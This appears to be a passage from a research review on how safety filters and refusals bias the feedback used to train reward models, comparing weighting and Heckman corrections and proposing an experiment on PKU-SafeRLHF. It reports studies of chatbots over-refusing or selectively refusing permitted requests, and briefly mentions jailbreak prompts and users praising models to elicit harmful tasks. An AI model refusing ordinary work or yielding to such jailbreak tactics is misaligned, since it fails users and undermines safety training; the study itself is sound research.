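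Payment companies can do this at larger scale. Michael Manapat, then a manager at the payment company Stripe, explained in a talk how blocking fraud had damaged its training data. A fraud model retrained after a year of blocking performed much worse than the old one, because the blocked payments had no outcomes. As a first solution, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* proposes letting through 5% of the payments that the model would block. In an example with invented numbers, the model flags 100,000 of a million payments, and 4,000 of the 5,000 released ones turn out to be fraudulent. The company can then estimate that 80% of the flagged payments, or 80,000, are fraudulent. It also knows of 10,000 frauds among the unflagged payments, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

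Manapat's improved version releases many payments just above the threshold, but perhaps only one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with the highest scores. The company learns most where the model is least certain. It can also set a monthly budget, such as $10,000, for fraud that it knowingly allows.

A chatbot company that released some borderline replies would learn less than Stripe does for the harm it allowed. Each payment that Stripe releases is eventually either disputed or not, but most chatbot users never leave a rating. Suppose the company releases 5% of 10,000 borderline replies and users rate 5% of those 500, giving it 25 ratings. In the test by Hu and colleagues described earlier, 16 of 120 blocked replies were harmful. At that rate, about 67 of the 500 would be harmful, or nearly three for every rating. Borderline replies are probably less harmful than blocked replies in general, and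 the company could get more ratings by asking users directly. Even so, annotators could rate all 500 without exposing any users to them.

The budget is also harder to set. Stripe can express the cost of letting a fraudulent payment through in dollars, but there is no comparable figure for the harm from a reply that helps someone hurt themselves. Random release is therefore hard to justify except for subjects where mistakes do little harm, such as swearing in fiction.

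### An AI judge rates the rest

A language model can rate every blocked reply for much less than human annotators would charge. Used alone, these ratings identify only the model's average rating, which may differ from the annotators' average. If annotators also rate a random sample of the blocked replies, the company can use their ratings to correct the model's.

For example, suppose the judge's ratings of 10,000 blocked replies average 0.35. Annotators rate a random sample of 500 of these replies, and their ratings average 0.28, while the judge's ratings of the same 500 average 0.36. The judge's ratings are too high by an average of 0.08, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 0.27. This is the doubly robust calculation, with the judge as the model that predicts ratings.

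The judge makes the estimate more precise if it usually agrees with the annotators. For example, if annotators' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.45 and the differences between their ratings and the judge's have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 500 human ratings are as informative as about 1,620 would be without the judge. The corrected average still measures annotators' opinions rather than users'.

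Individual scores are riskier to rely on than the average, because a judge can be accurate overall but still wrong about whole subjects. A judge trained to avoid harm may refuse to score a reply, or may mark a clear answer as unhelpful because it is dangerous. A judge trained on ratings of passed outputs has the same gap in its training data as the reward model it is supposed to help.

Credit scoring offers some evidence on invented labels. Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample from Monedo to test several ways of labelling rejected applicants. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid. A model trained only on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.798. Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter reduced it to 0.668. A developer who labels every blocked output as one users would dislike makes the same kind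 of assumption.

Kozodoi and colleagues got the best result, 0.817, with a more selective method. It excludes the rejected applicants who differ most from the accepted ones, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who differ least, because they add little information. A simple model labels only the remaining applicants it is confident about, and a more powerful model then trains on the enlarged dataset. Excluding the two groups contributed most to the improvement. An AI judge may likewise be most useful for blocked replies that resemble passed ones, with the most unusual replies left to human annotators.

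Guessed labels helped more with measuring a model's performance than with training it. Kozodoi and colleagues repeatedly assigned random labels to rejected applicants, with probabilities based on earlier risk scores, and averaged the results. This cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. But they could measure the improvement only because Monedo had made the random loans.

### Preference datasets that include unsafe answers

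Researchers outside the large companies rarely have access to blocked outputs, but several public datasets deliberately include unsafe answers. The two below come from Peking University.

| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 16,851 | 44,600 |
| Safety labels | 333,963, on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs | On 265,000 question-answer pairs |
| Harm labels | 14 categories | 19 categories and three levels of severity |
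| Preferences | 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and as many for harmlessness | 166,800 comparisons |
| Source of answers | Alpaca-7B | Three Alpaca models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |

Alpaca models are versions of Meta's open Llama models that researchers trained to follow instructions. In BeaverTails, 55% of the safety labels are "unsafe". Both datasets rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so clear instructions for making methamphetamine can rank as both more helpful and more harmful than another answer. A researcher can therefore hide the answers that a filter would block, train a reward model for helpfulness on the rest, and check its predictions against the hidden labels.

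The choice of filter would greatly affect such a test. Ji and colleagues ran several filters on PKU-SafeRLHF in 2024. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught only 5% of the unsafe answers and flagged 0.2% of the safe ones, so filtering with it would leave the data almost unchanged. Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of the unsafe answers and flagged 11% of the safe ones.

The choice of label matters too. When Wang and colleagues compared weighting methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, they used the severity of harm as the preference for the reward model to learn. Their results on that dataset therefore show how well each method recovers judgements of harm rather than users' approval.

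Another dataset, HH-RLHF, contains about 160,000 samples in two parts. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) describes how people built the harmlessness part: they tried to get harmful replies from a model and chose the more harmful ones, to steer the conversation further in that direction. BeaverTails-V includes images and, according to *SGM* (2025), has separate preferences for helpfulness and safety across 20 detailed harm categories.

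These datasets can't replace an audit of a real filter. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, many of them to fit a specified category of harm. In contrast, most of the replies blocked by the filter that Hu and colleagues tested were safe. The answers come from small models that write differently from current chatbots. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could use PKU-SafeRLHF to train a harmful assistant.

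The raters for BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF were paid annotators, not people who needed the answers. The records are also single questions and answers, without an account history or earlier conversations. A researcher who wants to simulate a filter that uses such information has to invent it and decide how strongly it is related to users' preferences.

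## Whether filters and refusals depend on things a reward model cannot see

Reweighting with propensities estimated from logs can't remove the bias if the filter acts on unrecorded information that also affects ratings. Some filters, such as OpenAI's account blocks and cross-conversation safeguards, clearly act on information that a reward model lacks.

It is harder to establish whether the same information predicts ratings. Most of the evidence below concerns refusals by models, not blocks by filters, but the same question arises because users can rate a refusal and not the answer the model might have written.

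### What counts as hidden

Even a complicated filter uses no information hidden from the reward model if it reads only the logged prompt and reply. A hidden variable causes bias only if it affects both a reply's chance of passing the filter and its rating.

| What the decision uses | Why it might also affect ratings | What the developer could record |
|---|---|---|
| Account history | Flagged users may want different answers | The account's risk score |
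| Earlier messages missing from the training data | The same reply may suit one conversation and not another | The full conversation |
| The model's hidden reasoning | The reasoning may draw on facts about the user | Those facts |
| A human reviewer's judgement | The reviewer may have seen the account or a complaint | Everything the reviewer saw |
| Details of the text that the reward model ignores | Users may notice the same details | The filter's own score |

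Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, and a filter could block a reply because of that reasoning. This adds no bias for a given prompt and reply if users, like the reward model, can't see the reasoning and the model reasoned only from the logged prompt, because the reasoning can then affect a rating only through the reply. It can add bias if the model also used a stored memory, such as that the user is a nurse, because nurses may rate the same reply differently. A human reviewer who sees only the logged text adds no bias, even if the reviewer's decisions are erratic.

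The last row of the table is easier to overlook. Even when the log contains everything the filter read, the reward model may use only part of it. The effect of this has been measured in at least one case.

### Missing labels that depended on age

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked language models to infer the race of 19,998 registered voters in North Carolina from their names. The state's records contain each voter's self-reported race, age and party, so the researchers could calculate exactly how missing labels changed an estimate.

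Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, labelled about half of the voters. It explicitly refused for 21% and answered "Unknown", which the instructions allowed, for 29%. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. The gap estimated from Haiku's labels was about 10.3 years, which is 6.0 years too large.

Some of the error came from wrong labels. To isolate the rest, Pipal and colleagues used the voters' true race but kept only those whom Haiku had labelled, and the gap was still 4.4 years too large. Almost all of this remaining error came from the "Unknown" answers. Black voters who received that answer averaged 55.0 years old, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so dropping them lowered the average age of those who remained. Explicit refusals had the opposite effect. Black voters in that group averaged 47.5, and dropping only the explicit refusals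 would have reduced the gap by 1.3 years.

Weighting the labelled voters by race can't remove this bias, because the selection happened within each race. Haiku received only a name and a country code, so its answers could depend on age only through the name. An analyst would need the full names, not just the race labels, to try to estimate how often Haiku labels each kind of name and reweight accordingly. A reward model that captures a reply's subject but misses its tone would have the same problem as an analyst with only race labels if both the filter and users reacted to tone.

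The cause of the pattern is uncertain. Pipal and colleagues suggest that distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, but they couldn't test this. They also couldn't tell whether uncertainty or safety training produced the "Unknown" answers. Safety training may explain some of the missing labels. A voter's county is useful evidence about race, but adding it to the request reduced the share that Haiku labelled from 54% to 31%. Adding the county also made the request look more like a question about an identifiable person.

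The same missing labels biased another estimate much less. The true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 53 percentage points, and selection changed the estimate by only about 4 points. So a developer who finds that a filter hardly affects one measure, such as how often users copy a reply, can't assume it hardly affects thumbs-up ratings.

The researchers largely fixed the age estimate by filling Haiku's gaps with labels from pyethnicity, a program that labels every name, which cut the error in the age gap to 0.1 years. But pyethnicity made mistakes of its own, and the combined labels understated the registration gap by half. Pyethnicity was correct for 90% of the voters Haiku had labelled but only 67% of the others. An AI judge's accuracy could drop similarly on blocked outputs, and a developer wouldn't notice by testing the judge on outputs that passed.

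### How much of a refusal the text explains

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used this randomness to study refusals in two public collections of chat logs. For example, two users sent the open model Vicuna-13b identical requests for a gangster's speech, and it refused one and answered the other. If the responses differed only by chance, the refusal was unrelated to who the users were.

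Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the prompt's content and a moderation score. In 7 of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. For Koala-13b, the adjustment shrank the difference from 21 points to 3. Refusals were more common on risky prompts, and people who wrote those prompts tended to leave early whatever the model did. The recorded text explained most of the apparent effect in that case, which is encouraging for reweighting. The adjustment made much less difference for older versions of GPT-4.

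Some hidden variables had little effect on the estimates. In the largest datasets, the refusal rate tripled over the months of data collection, but adjusting for the date changed the estimates by at most 0.13 points.

Kireyev describes two ways the adjustment could still fail. The model might react to a writing style that the numerical summary of the prompt misses, or it might recognise a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) that looks ordinary in the summary. Either feature could also affect whether the user continues. One of the two sites also let users change how random the replies were, but did not record who did so. In 6 of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor could overturn the result only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal.

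Differences between users also affected the estimates. In one set of GPT-3.5 logs, refusals appeared to make people 8.2 points more likely to continue. When Kireyev compared only prompts from different users, the figure fell to 1.9, though neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. Much of the difference came from frustrated users who kept retrying refused requests. A reward model that treated every further message as approval would count these retries as signs of satisfaction.

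Refusals can also be too predictable for reweighting. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the recorded features predicted a refusal with a probability above 90%. When the text predicts refusals this well, unobservables have little left to explain, but the developer has a positivity problem because very few answers remain to reweight.

The visible features that trigger a refusal may be poor measures of harm. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 social groups into 800 hostile requests and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. On average, the models refused more often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender than when it was American, Taoist or male, although the requests were otherwise identical. GPT-4o showed no significant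 difference by gender.

Selection by the group named in the prompt is selection on observables if the reward model receives the prompt as input, even if the selection is unfair. The group would be hidden from the reward model if the developer removed group names before training, for example to protect privacy. The results concern the models' own refusals. Khorramrouz and Levy ran Gemini with its adjustable filter off and with the filter set to block only text with a high probability of harm, and the mix of responses didn't change significantly.

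### When a study can't separate refusals from blocks

Two models can also treat the same text differently. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, asked 25 AI judges to choose the more relevant of two passages from a collection of COVID-19 research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the requests, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. If a developer pools feedback on several models without recording which model wrote each reply, the model's identity becomes a hidden variable.

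Bellibatlu and colleagues call these cases refusals, but they counted only requests that the provider had flagged as declined. Anthropic uses that flag only when a classifier stops a response, so many of Sonnet's missing verdicts were probably filter blocks. They would have counted a written refusal as unreadable output, a separate category that made up another 17% of Sonnet's responses.

The missing verdicts made it hard to measure how often Sonnet gave the same verdict when the researchers reworded a question. Because rewording can change whether a judge answers, they calculated worst-case bounds, which put Sonnet's consistency between 49% and 75%. A developer who used Sonnet to rate blocked medical outputs could face similar uncertainty.

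Dai and colleagues also counted both kinds of refusal in their study of social issues. DeepSeek often returned an error code with the message "Content Exists Risk", while other refusals came as text, which the researchers identified using a list of phrases. The distinction may not matter when measuring how much content a service withholds, but it does matter for feedback.

### Whether users like what gets withheld

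The feedback omits whatever approval or disapproval users would have given the withheld replies. Votes on refusals are partial evidence of how users would have reacted to those replies.

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). A classifier separated refusals on ethical grounds from refusals where the model lacked the technical ability to help. Ethical refusals won much less often than technical refusals or ordinary replies. Kireyev reports the study's win rates as 8% for ethical refusals and 36% otherwise.

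The penalty was smaller when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as a request involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and specific to the request. Users therefore objected less to refusals on some of the subjects where filters are most active. The votes compare a refusal with another model's reply, so they don't show what users would have thought of the answer the refusing model withheld.

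In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial answers drew the least negative. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in people's judgements of what a chatbot should do, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. This is some evidence against a large hidden bias. Filters use an account's history to estimate the user's intent, and if people with good and bad intentions rate a reply alike, blocking more of one group doesn't change the average rating. But expertise or profession may affect ratings more than intent does, and people in a study may behave differently from someone with a real harmful purpose.

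People also dislike refusals that have nothing to do with safety. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations (false answers presented as true). When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Seeing refusals did not significantly change participants' satisfaction with the other replies. This is reassuring for the randomised thresholds proposed earlier as instruments, which fail if annoyance at a block lowers ratings of everything else. However, people might stay annoyed for longer when told they broke the rules than when told the model doesn't know the answer.

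Chat logs contain more direct evidence that some users approve of unsafe replies. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in users' next messages, such as "Great job!", and scored 6,000 prompts for toxicity. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. The researchers also read examples and found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing improper requests. In one of the two datasets, many of the prompts that led to praise were jailbreak attempts, and users praised the model to encourage it to do harmful tasks, so the praise may be more a tactic than an opinion of the reply.

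The same study also contains contrary evidence: the refusal rate was about the same whether users praised the reply, complained or did neither. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in one dataset and under 1% in the other. But each group contained only 1,000 replies. At a refusal rate of 2.5%, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a one-point difference. The feedback labels were also noisy. The language model that Liu and colleagues used to sort messages into praise, complaints and neither agreed with human annotators on only 55% of turns in fully annotated conversations.

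These findings make it plausible that users would have liked some of what filters block, but whether reweighting works depends on differences between people who receive the same text. Suppose every user who asks for a certain blocked recipe would love it. The filter then removes a lot of approval from the data, but the users it blocks have the same opinion of the recipe as those it lets through. The correlation ρ in the Heckman model is therefore zero for that recipe, and releasing a few copies at random and weighting them correctly would correct the estimate. If only users with flagged accounts would love it, ρ is not zero and the weights have to depend on the account.

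### What users were trying to do

A person's purpose could affect both what they ask and how they judge the reply. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examined this in the experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness described earlier, in which reward models did little better than guessing on combinations missing from their training data. They varied how often the rater's objective matched the type of prompt, from half the time, when the two were unrelated, to always.

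Every model received the rater's objective as an input, so the models failed because combinations of prompt and objective were missing, not because the objective was unrecorded. The simplest model processed the objective and the text together. A second model processed the text first and then used a separate output for each objective, which worked significantly better on mismatched pairs. A third did better still by also training the text-processing part to discard clues about the objective. This gain was largest when prompts and objectives were strongly linked, but no design overcame a perfect link.

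Changing the design wouldn't be enough without a record of the objective. If a company let its approved safety testers through the filter more often than other users, the testers' opinions would count for too much, as the opinions of users with clean accounts did in the earlier example.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real objectives are usually not recorded. They suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from demographic details and past conversations. The second method would require a reward model to use much the same personal information as an account-based filter.

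### How strong a hidden influence would have to be

Even a strong hidden influence causes little bias for replies that nearly always pass. The table gives three pairs of pass rates for a reply that 70% of users like. In each row, the odds of passing are about three times as high for users who would like the reply as for those who would not.

| Pass rate, users who like it | Pass rate, users who dislike it | Observed approval |
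|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 70.4% |
| 75% | 50% | 77.8% |
| 3% | 1% | 87.5% |

A developer can probably ignore account history for recipes and homework. The danger is mostly in borderline subjects such as drugs and computer security, where the filter blocks a large share of replies.

The studies above do not show how large the influence is for these subjects. Pasch, Kireyev, Liu and colleagues, and Khorramrouz and Levy studied refusals. Pipal and colleagues studied refusals and expressions of uncertainty, and Bellibatlu and colleagues probably measured some filter blocks, but neither study had user ratings. None of the studies observed both a filter that used account history and the opinions of the people it blocked.

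A company could partly answer this question by running 10,000 of its logged prompts and replies through the same version of the filter again, without any account information. If the filter makes the same decision in 9,950 cases, hidden information changed at most 50 of the original decisions, provided that the log kept all the text the filter read. The company would also have to check the subjects of those 50 cases, because they could make up most of the blocked replies on a single subject. The test can't show whether the affected users would have rated the replies differently. The company needs their ratings for that, and it can collect them by recording an account-based filter's decisions before letting the filter block replies.

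## How the corrections performed when compared

No published study appears to have compared these corrections on preference data that excluded outputs blocked by a safety filter. The closest evidence comes from simulated data, search results, reward models trained on simulated user reactions, and a test of language models' reasoning. In each case, the researchers knew most or all of the outcomes that selection had hidden, so they could check the corrections against them.

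### Exact weights can do worse than none

Howe compared weighting and the Heckman correction most directly. Each simulated case had one feature, x, and an outcome that followed a wavy upward curve plus random error. The chance of selection fell from about 95% to about 5% as x rose. Selection also depended on a random instrument and on an unobserved factor correlated with the error in the outcome. Selection kept about half of the 2,000 cases in each training pool.

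Howe trained groups of five neural networks on the survivors and tested them in the region where at most 30% of cases had survived. A 90% interval should contain the true outcome nine times out of ten. The table gives averages over eight runs with an error correlation of 0.9.

| Method | Outcomes inside the 90% intervals | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 0.44 |
| Exact propensity weights | 43.1% | 0.68 |
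| Two-step Heckman, with the instrument | 88.9% | 0.002 |

After weighting, the bias was larger than the random error's standard deviation of 0.5. The weights used the true probability of selection given x and the instrument, but they still increased the bias because they gave the most influence to the most distorted outputs that passed the filter.

Suppose half of all copies of a reply face a loose filter setting that passes 50% of them, and half face a strict one that passes 5%. With Howe's correlation and error size, the surviving ratings are too high by 0.36 under the loose setting and by 0.93 under the strict one. Without weights, the loose setting supplies ten of every eleven surviving ratings, and the average bias is 0.41. Weights of 2 and 20 make the two groups equal again and raise the average bias to 0.64. This happens because a copy with a 5% chance of passing gets through only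 if the unseen influence is unusually favourable, so its rating is the least typical, yet it counts ten times as much as the rating of a copy with a 50% chance.

Recording the unseen influence would not have fixed the weights in this simulation, because once it is known, every case is certain either to pass or to fail, which violates positivity. Weighting was easier in the earlier example with clean and flagged accounts because both groups had some chance of passing.

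Howe also tested a network with the same extra component for predicting selection but with the error correlation fixed at zero. It reached only 69.3% coverage, so the improvement came from modelling the correlation. Joint maximum likelihood did about as well as the two-step method, at 89.1%.

Without the instrument, the two-step method covered 40.3% of outcomes, with a bias of 0.78. Joint maximum likelihood covered 84.7%, but its bias was 0.58 and it estimated the error correlation at 0.14 instead of 0.9. The predictions of its five networks varied so much that their wide intervals often contained the outcome despite the bias, so a developer who checked only the coverage would have concluded that the correction worked.

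In a second test, Howe took real data on Californian house prices and wine quality and deleted half the cases by a known rule that combined a hidden influence with an instrument. Howe then measured calibration error, which grows as the intervals' actual coverage moves further from their stated coverage.

| Method | House prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.201 | 0.223 |
| Exact propensity weights | 0.235 | 0.252 |
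| Two-step Heckman | 0.051 | 0.138 |
| Trained on all cases before deletion | 0.026 | 0.049 |

Weighting again did worse than no correction. The Heckman correction repaired most of the damage on the house-price data and about half on the wine data, where the errors are not normally distributed. When Howe removed the hidden influence, the correction did not make the results worse.

These tests differ greatly from safety filtering. The simulated data followed the Heckman equations exactly, the inputs were a few numbers instead of text, and the outcomes were continuous measurements instead of choices. Every simulated case also had some chance of selection, unlike a reply that a fixed threshold always blocks. The results are good evidence that weighting can do harm when there is a strong hidden influence, but weaker evidence that the Heckman correction would succeed on chatbot replies, because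 Howe supplied the valid instrument that a developer would have to find.

### A hard cutoff in search results

An older comparison by Ovaisi and colleagues did include outputs that could not receive feedback. They studied search engines that show only the top few results, so users cannot click on anything lower. They used a Yahoo dataset in which experts had judged every document's relevance. They trained a first ranker on 1% of the data, let it rank the rest, and simulated clicks on the documents above a cutoff.

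Users also tend to click items near the top of a list regardless of what they are, which is called position bias. In the simulation, a user clicked a relevant document at rank i with probability 1/i^η, where η sets the severity of the bias. A relevant document in fifth place gets a click 45% of the time if η is 0.5, 20% if it is 1, and 9% if it is 1.5.

On a small dataset of 1,266 queries, a Heckman ranker placed relevant documents higher on average than propensity weighting did when position bias (η) was 0, 0.5 or 1, and lower when it was 1.5. On a measure that emphasizes the top of the list, the Heckman ranker was already behind at 1. On a larger dataset, with 19,944 training queries, it did better than propensity weighting at every level of position bias, though its lead shrank as the bias grew. Adding the two rankers' scores for each document worked better on the larger dataset than either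 method alone.

Weighting did worse than no correction on the small dataset when a tenth of the clicks fell on irrelevant documents and users saw 15 results or fewer. This is probably because a mistaken click far down the list gets a large weight. With η at 1, a click in tenth place counts ten times as much as a click in first place.

The Heckman ranker had no instrument, since both of its equations used the same 700 features. Its success is therefore surprising given Howe's results, but the test's set-up may explain it. The weights it was compared with were designed to correct for a document's position in the list, not for the cutoff, so they were a weak baseline. The first ranker also used only recorded features, so the test had no hidden influence of the kind that makes weighting fail.

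Ovaisi and colleagues also kept the λ term when they ranked new documents, whereas the standard correction leaves it out. λ depends on how likely the first ranker was to show a document, and that ranker was trained on the experts' judgements. Including λ may simply have given the new ranker some of the information from those judgements. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to give the reward model the probability that the safety filter passes each reply. That would help only if the probability were a guide to what users like, which safety filters, unlike search rankers, aren't built to predict.

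### Reward models and simulated reactions

Only one of the four comparisons, the tests by Wang and colleagues tabulated earlier, trained reward models for language models. Propensity weighting had mixed results in those tests. Their own model, ImplicitRM, did better. It estimates both whether users like each reply and whether they are inclined to react to it. Its R² was 0.52 on UltraFeedback, 0.31 on HelpSteer, and 0.79 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the uncorrected model's was 0.55.

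The comparison also included methods that learn from positive and unlabelled examples. These don't treat a missing reaction as a dislike, and most assume every liked reply is equally likely to attract a reaction. The best of them reached 0.75, 0.48 and 0.28 on the three datasets, close to ImplicitRM and well above propensity weighting. Most of ImplicitRM's lead over propensity weighting therefore seems to come from how it handles missing reactions, and less from estimating how the chance of a reaction varies between replies.

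Wang and colleagues simulated the missing feedback from the true labels. Users who disliked a reply were half as likely to be inclined to react as those who liked it, and only likes from users who reacted counted as visible feedback. They then hid or revealed likes at random to reach a chosen share of visible likes. ImplicitRM's R² on UltraFeedback was about 0.65 higher than the uncorrected model's when 10% of likes were visible, and about 0.10 higher when 90% were.

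R² can exaggerate such differences, because it falls when a reward model gets the scale of its scores wrong, even if their order is right. Suppose users like half of all replies, and a reward model gives every liked reply 0.5 and every disliked one 0. It ranks all liked replies above all disliked ones, but its R² is 0.5, close to the uncorrected model's score on PKU-SafeRLHF. If likes go missing at random, a model that treats missing feedback as dislike will make roughly this error, which would matter little to a developer who only needs to rank replies.

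Wang and colleagues partly answered this concern by using the reward models to train chatbots. They ran 20 steps of reinforcement learning on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and another language model judged the chatbots' replies to harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of attempts to provoke harmful replies, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave safe replies 83.8% of the time when trained with the uncorrected reward model and 92.6% when trained with ImplicitRM. On WildGuardMix, another such set, the figures were 76.5% and 88.3%.

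The judge counted every refusal as safe, though, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored 100%. The reward models had also learned the severity of harm, and nobody measured whether the chatbots stayed helpful. The result shows that a better estimate of harm produced less harmful chatbots, but not that any correction recovered users' approval of replies they never saw.

The simulation also differs from safety filtering in which feedback is missing. Any liked reply in the simulation could receive visible feedback, so the visible likes were spread over every subject, whereas a safety filter removes almost all feedback on some subjects and leaves feedback on others intact.

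### What weighting leaves behind

In the test of language models' reasoning, the selection came from the models' own mistakes, and the researchers planted no hidden influence. When Pan and Pan weighted GLM-5.3's solved tasks, about 5 to 6 points of the 7.4-point gap remained, even though the weights used a variable that was related to selection.

The same test on three more models that made mistakes gave gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, all in the same direction, but the confidence intervals for the two smallest gaps include zero. Two other models solved every task, so nothing was excluded and there could be no gap.

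Pan and Pan used the covariance formula from earlier and found that 43% of GLM-5.3's gap lay between tasks with different numbers of operations. When they grouped the same tasks by how far the edit moved the correct answer, 27% of the gap lay between groups. In both cases, the rest lay within groups of tasks that looked alike on the chosen measure. It could come from hidden influences or from a crude measure of difficulty, and the study can't separate the two. A developer who weights feedback by subject would face the same uncertainty and, without knowing the true rate, couldn't tell how much of the gap was left.

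The treatment of missing answers also affected the results. Pan and Pan counted answers they couldn't read as failures, and every gap shrank when they dropped those answers instead. Wang and colleagues' weighted methods similarly counted a lack of response as dislike.

These arithmetic tasks are again very different from safety filtering, because an arithmetic answer is right or wrong whoever reads it. But adjusting for an obvious cause of selection removed at most a third of the bias on these tasks, which weakens one argument for weighting, that such an adjustment will remove most of the bias.

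### Scores that hide the damage

A correction can improve a reward model overall but make it much worse on the prompts that matter most for safety filtering. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a method that reweights preference pairs to stop a reward model from favouring long replies. With one set of weights, accuracy fell by 44.1 percentage points on the easy version of a test in which a full answer should beat a refusal. The training data contained 3,466 pairs in which a refusal had lost, often to a much longer answer, and accuracy fell because the method had reduced the weight of many of these pairs. Resetting the weights of 2,112 of them to 1 shrank the drop to 13.3 points.

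Those weights corrected for length, not for missing feedback, but propensity weights also change how much each kind of pair counts. Refusals are common where filters are strict, so an average over all subjects could hide a similar loss. Suppose 90% of test pairs contain only passed replies and 10% contain a blocked one. A reward model that is 75% accurate on the former and 50% on the latter is 72.5% accurate overall. If a correction changes those accuracies to 74% and 60%, overall accuracy rises only to 72.6%, even though the model has gone from guessing to being useful on pairs with a blocked reply.

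A score on stored outputs also can't show what a chatbot will write after training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long replies. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy.

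They also proved that this kind of failure can be undetectable from any score on a fixed test set. The proof constructs four situations with the same reward model, correction and test data, but different starting chatbots. Every score computed from the test data is identical in all four, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of each output. Yet the correction succeeds in the first situation, succeeds but introduces another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another for no gain in the third, and does more harm than good in the fourth. The starting chatbot determines which of the reward model's errors show up in training, because training multiplies the chatbot's probability of giving each reply by exp(reward/β). Stored outputs from other sources contain no information about that chatbot.

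The theorem covers corrections that remove a reward model's reliance on a feature such as length. A correction for filtering has a different aim, but it also changes the reward model before a chatbot trains on it, so the same gap between test data and trained behaviour exists. Lamparth and colleagues prove that evaluators can tell the four outcomes apart by measuring the true reward and the other unwanted features in the outputs of chatbots trained with and without the correction. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none for which all of this evidence was reported.

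In drug discovery, models that predict a compound's toxicity learn from compounds that chemists chose to test, and compounds rejected as dangerous usually have no test results. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, distinguish a model's error on the tested compounds, on all the compounds chemists ever proposed, and on those it will be used on next, such as compounds designed by generative AI. For a reward model, these three groups correspond to the outputs that passed the filter, everything the old chatbot wrote, and everything the new chatbot writes.

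Suppose a reward model misjudges 25% of the old chatbot's pairs that passed the filter, 27.5% of all the old chatbot's pairs, and 35% of the new chatbot's. If users' tastes have stayed the same, the filter accounts for 2.5 points of the 10-point increase and the change of chatbot for the other 7.5. Even a perfect correction for filtering would remove only the 2.5 points. Dunn and Beltran note that this only divides up the increase and doesn't provide a way to measure it, since the two higher error rates can't be calculated from the surviving records. Measuring them requires someone to label the missing outputs.

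### The data and the filter

The missing experiment therefore needs a dataset in which people have judged every output, so that researchers can hide some judgements and check the corrections against them. PKU-SafeRLHF is suitable because it has separate helpfulness and harmlessness rankings for each pair of answers. The experiment would set aside a test set of prompts, then run a real guardrail over every answer.

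The guardrail has to remove a substantial share of the answers, which rules out OpenAI's moderation classifier. Ji and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 flagged 87% of unsafe answers and 11% of safe ones. At those rates, if half the answers are unsafe, it would flag about 49% of all answers, which could leave well under 100,000 pairs.

Testing a second guardrail would show whether the results depend on how one product defines harm. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrails on 257,210 web sentences that older filters had passed, and each flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of them. Nearly a quarter of Qwen3Guard's flags were for politically sensitive topics. An experiment with Qwen3Guard would therefore remove judgements on politics as well as on weapons or drugs.

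The guardrail would then hide feedback in three ways, one for each kind of selection derived earlier.

**The filter uses only the text.** One version blocks every flagged answer. Another lets through a random tenth of them, so a pair with one flagged answer has a propensity of 0.1 and a pair with two has a propensity of 0.01. The reward model gets the same text as the filter in both versions, but only the second version satisfies positivity.

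**The filter also depends on a hidden trait.** The researchers assign each pair at random to one of two simulated groups of users. One group chooses the more helpful answer and the other chooses the less harmful one, using the dataset's real rankings. When the flagged answer is both more helpful and more harmful, half of all users prefer it. If the filter releases flagged answers to 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, only 25% of the choices that survive the filter are for the flagged answer. Because the reward model isn't given the groups, it learns a reward gap of −1.10 instead of zero.

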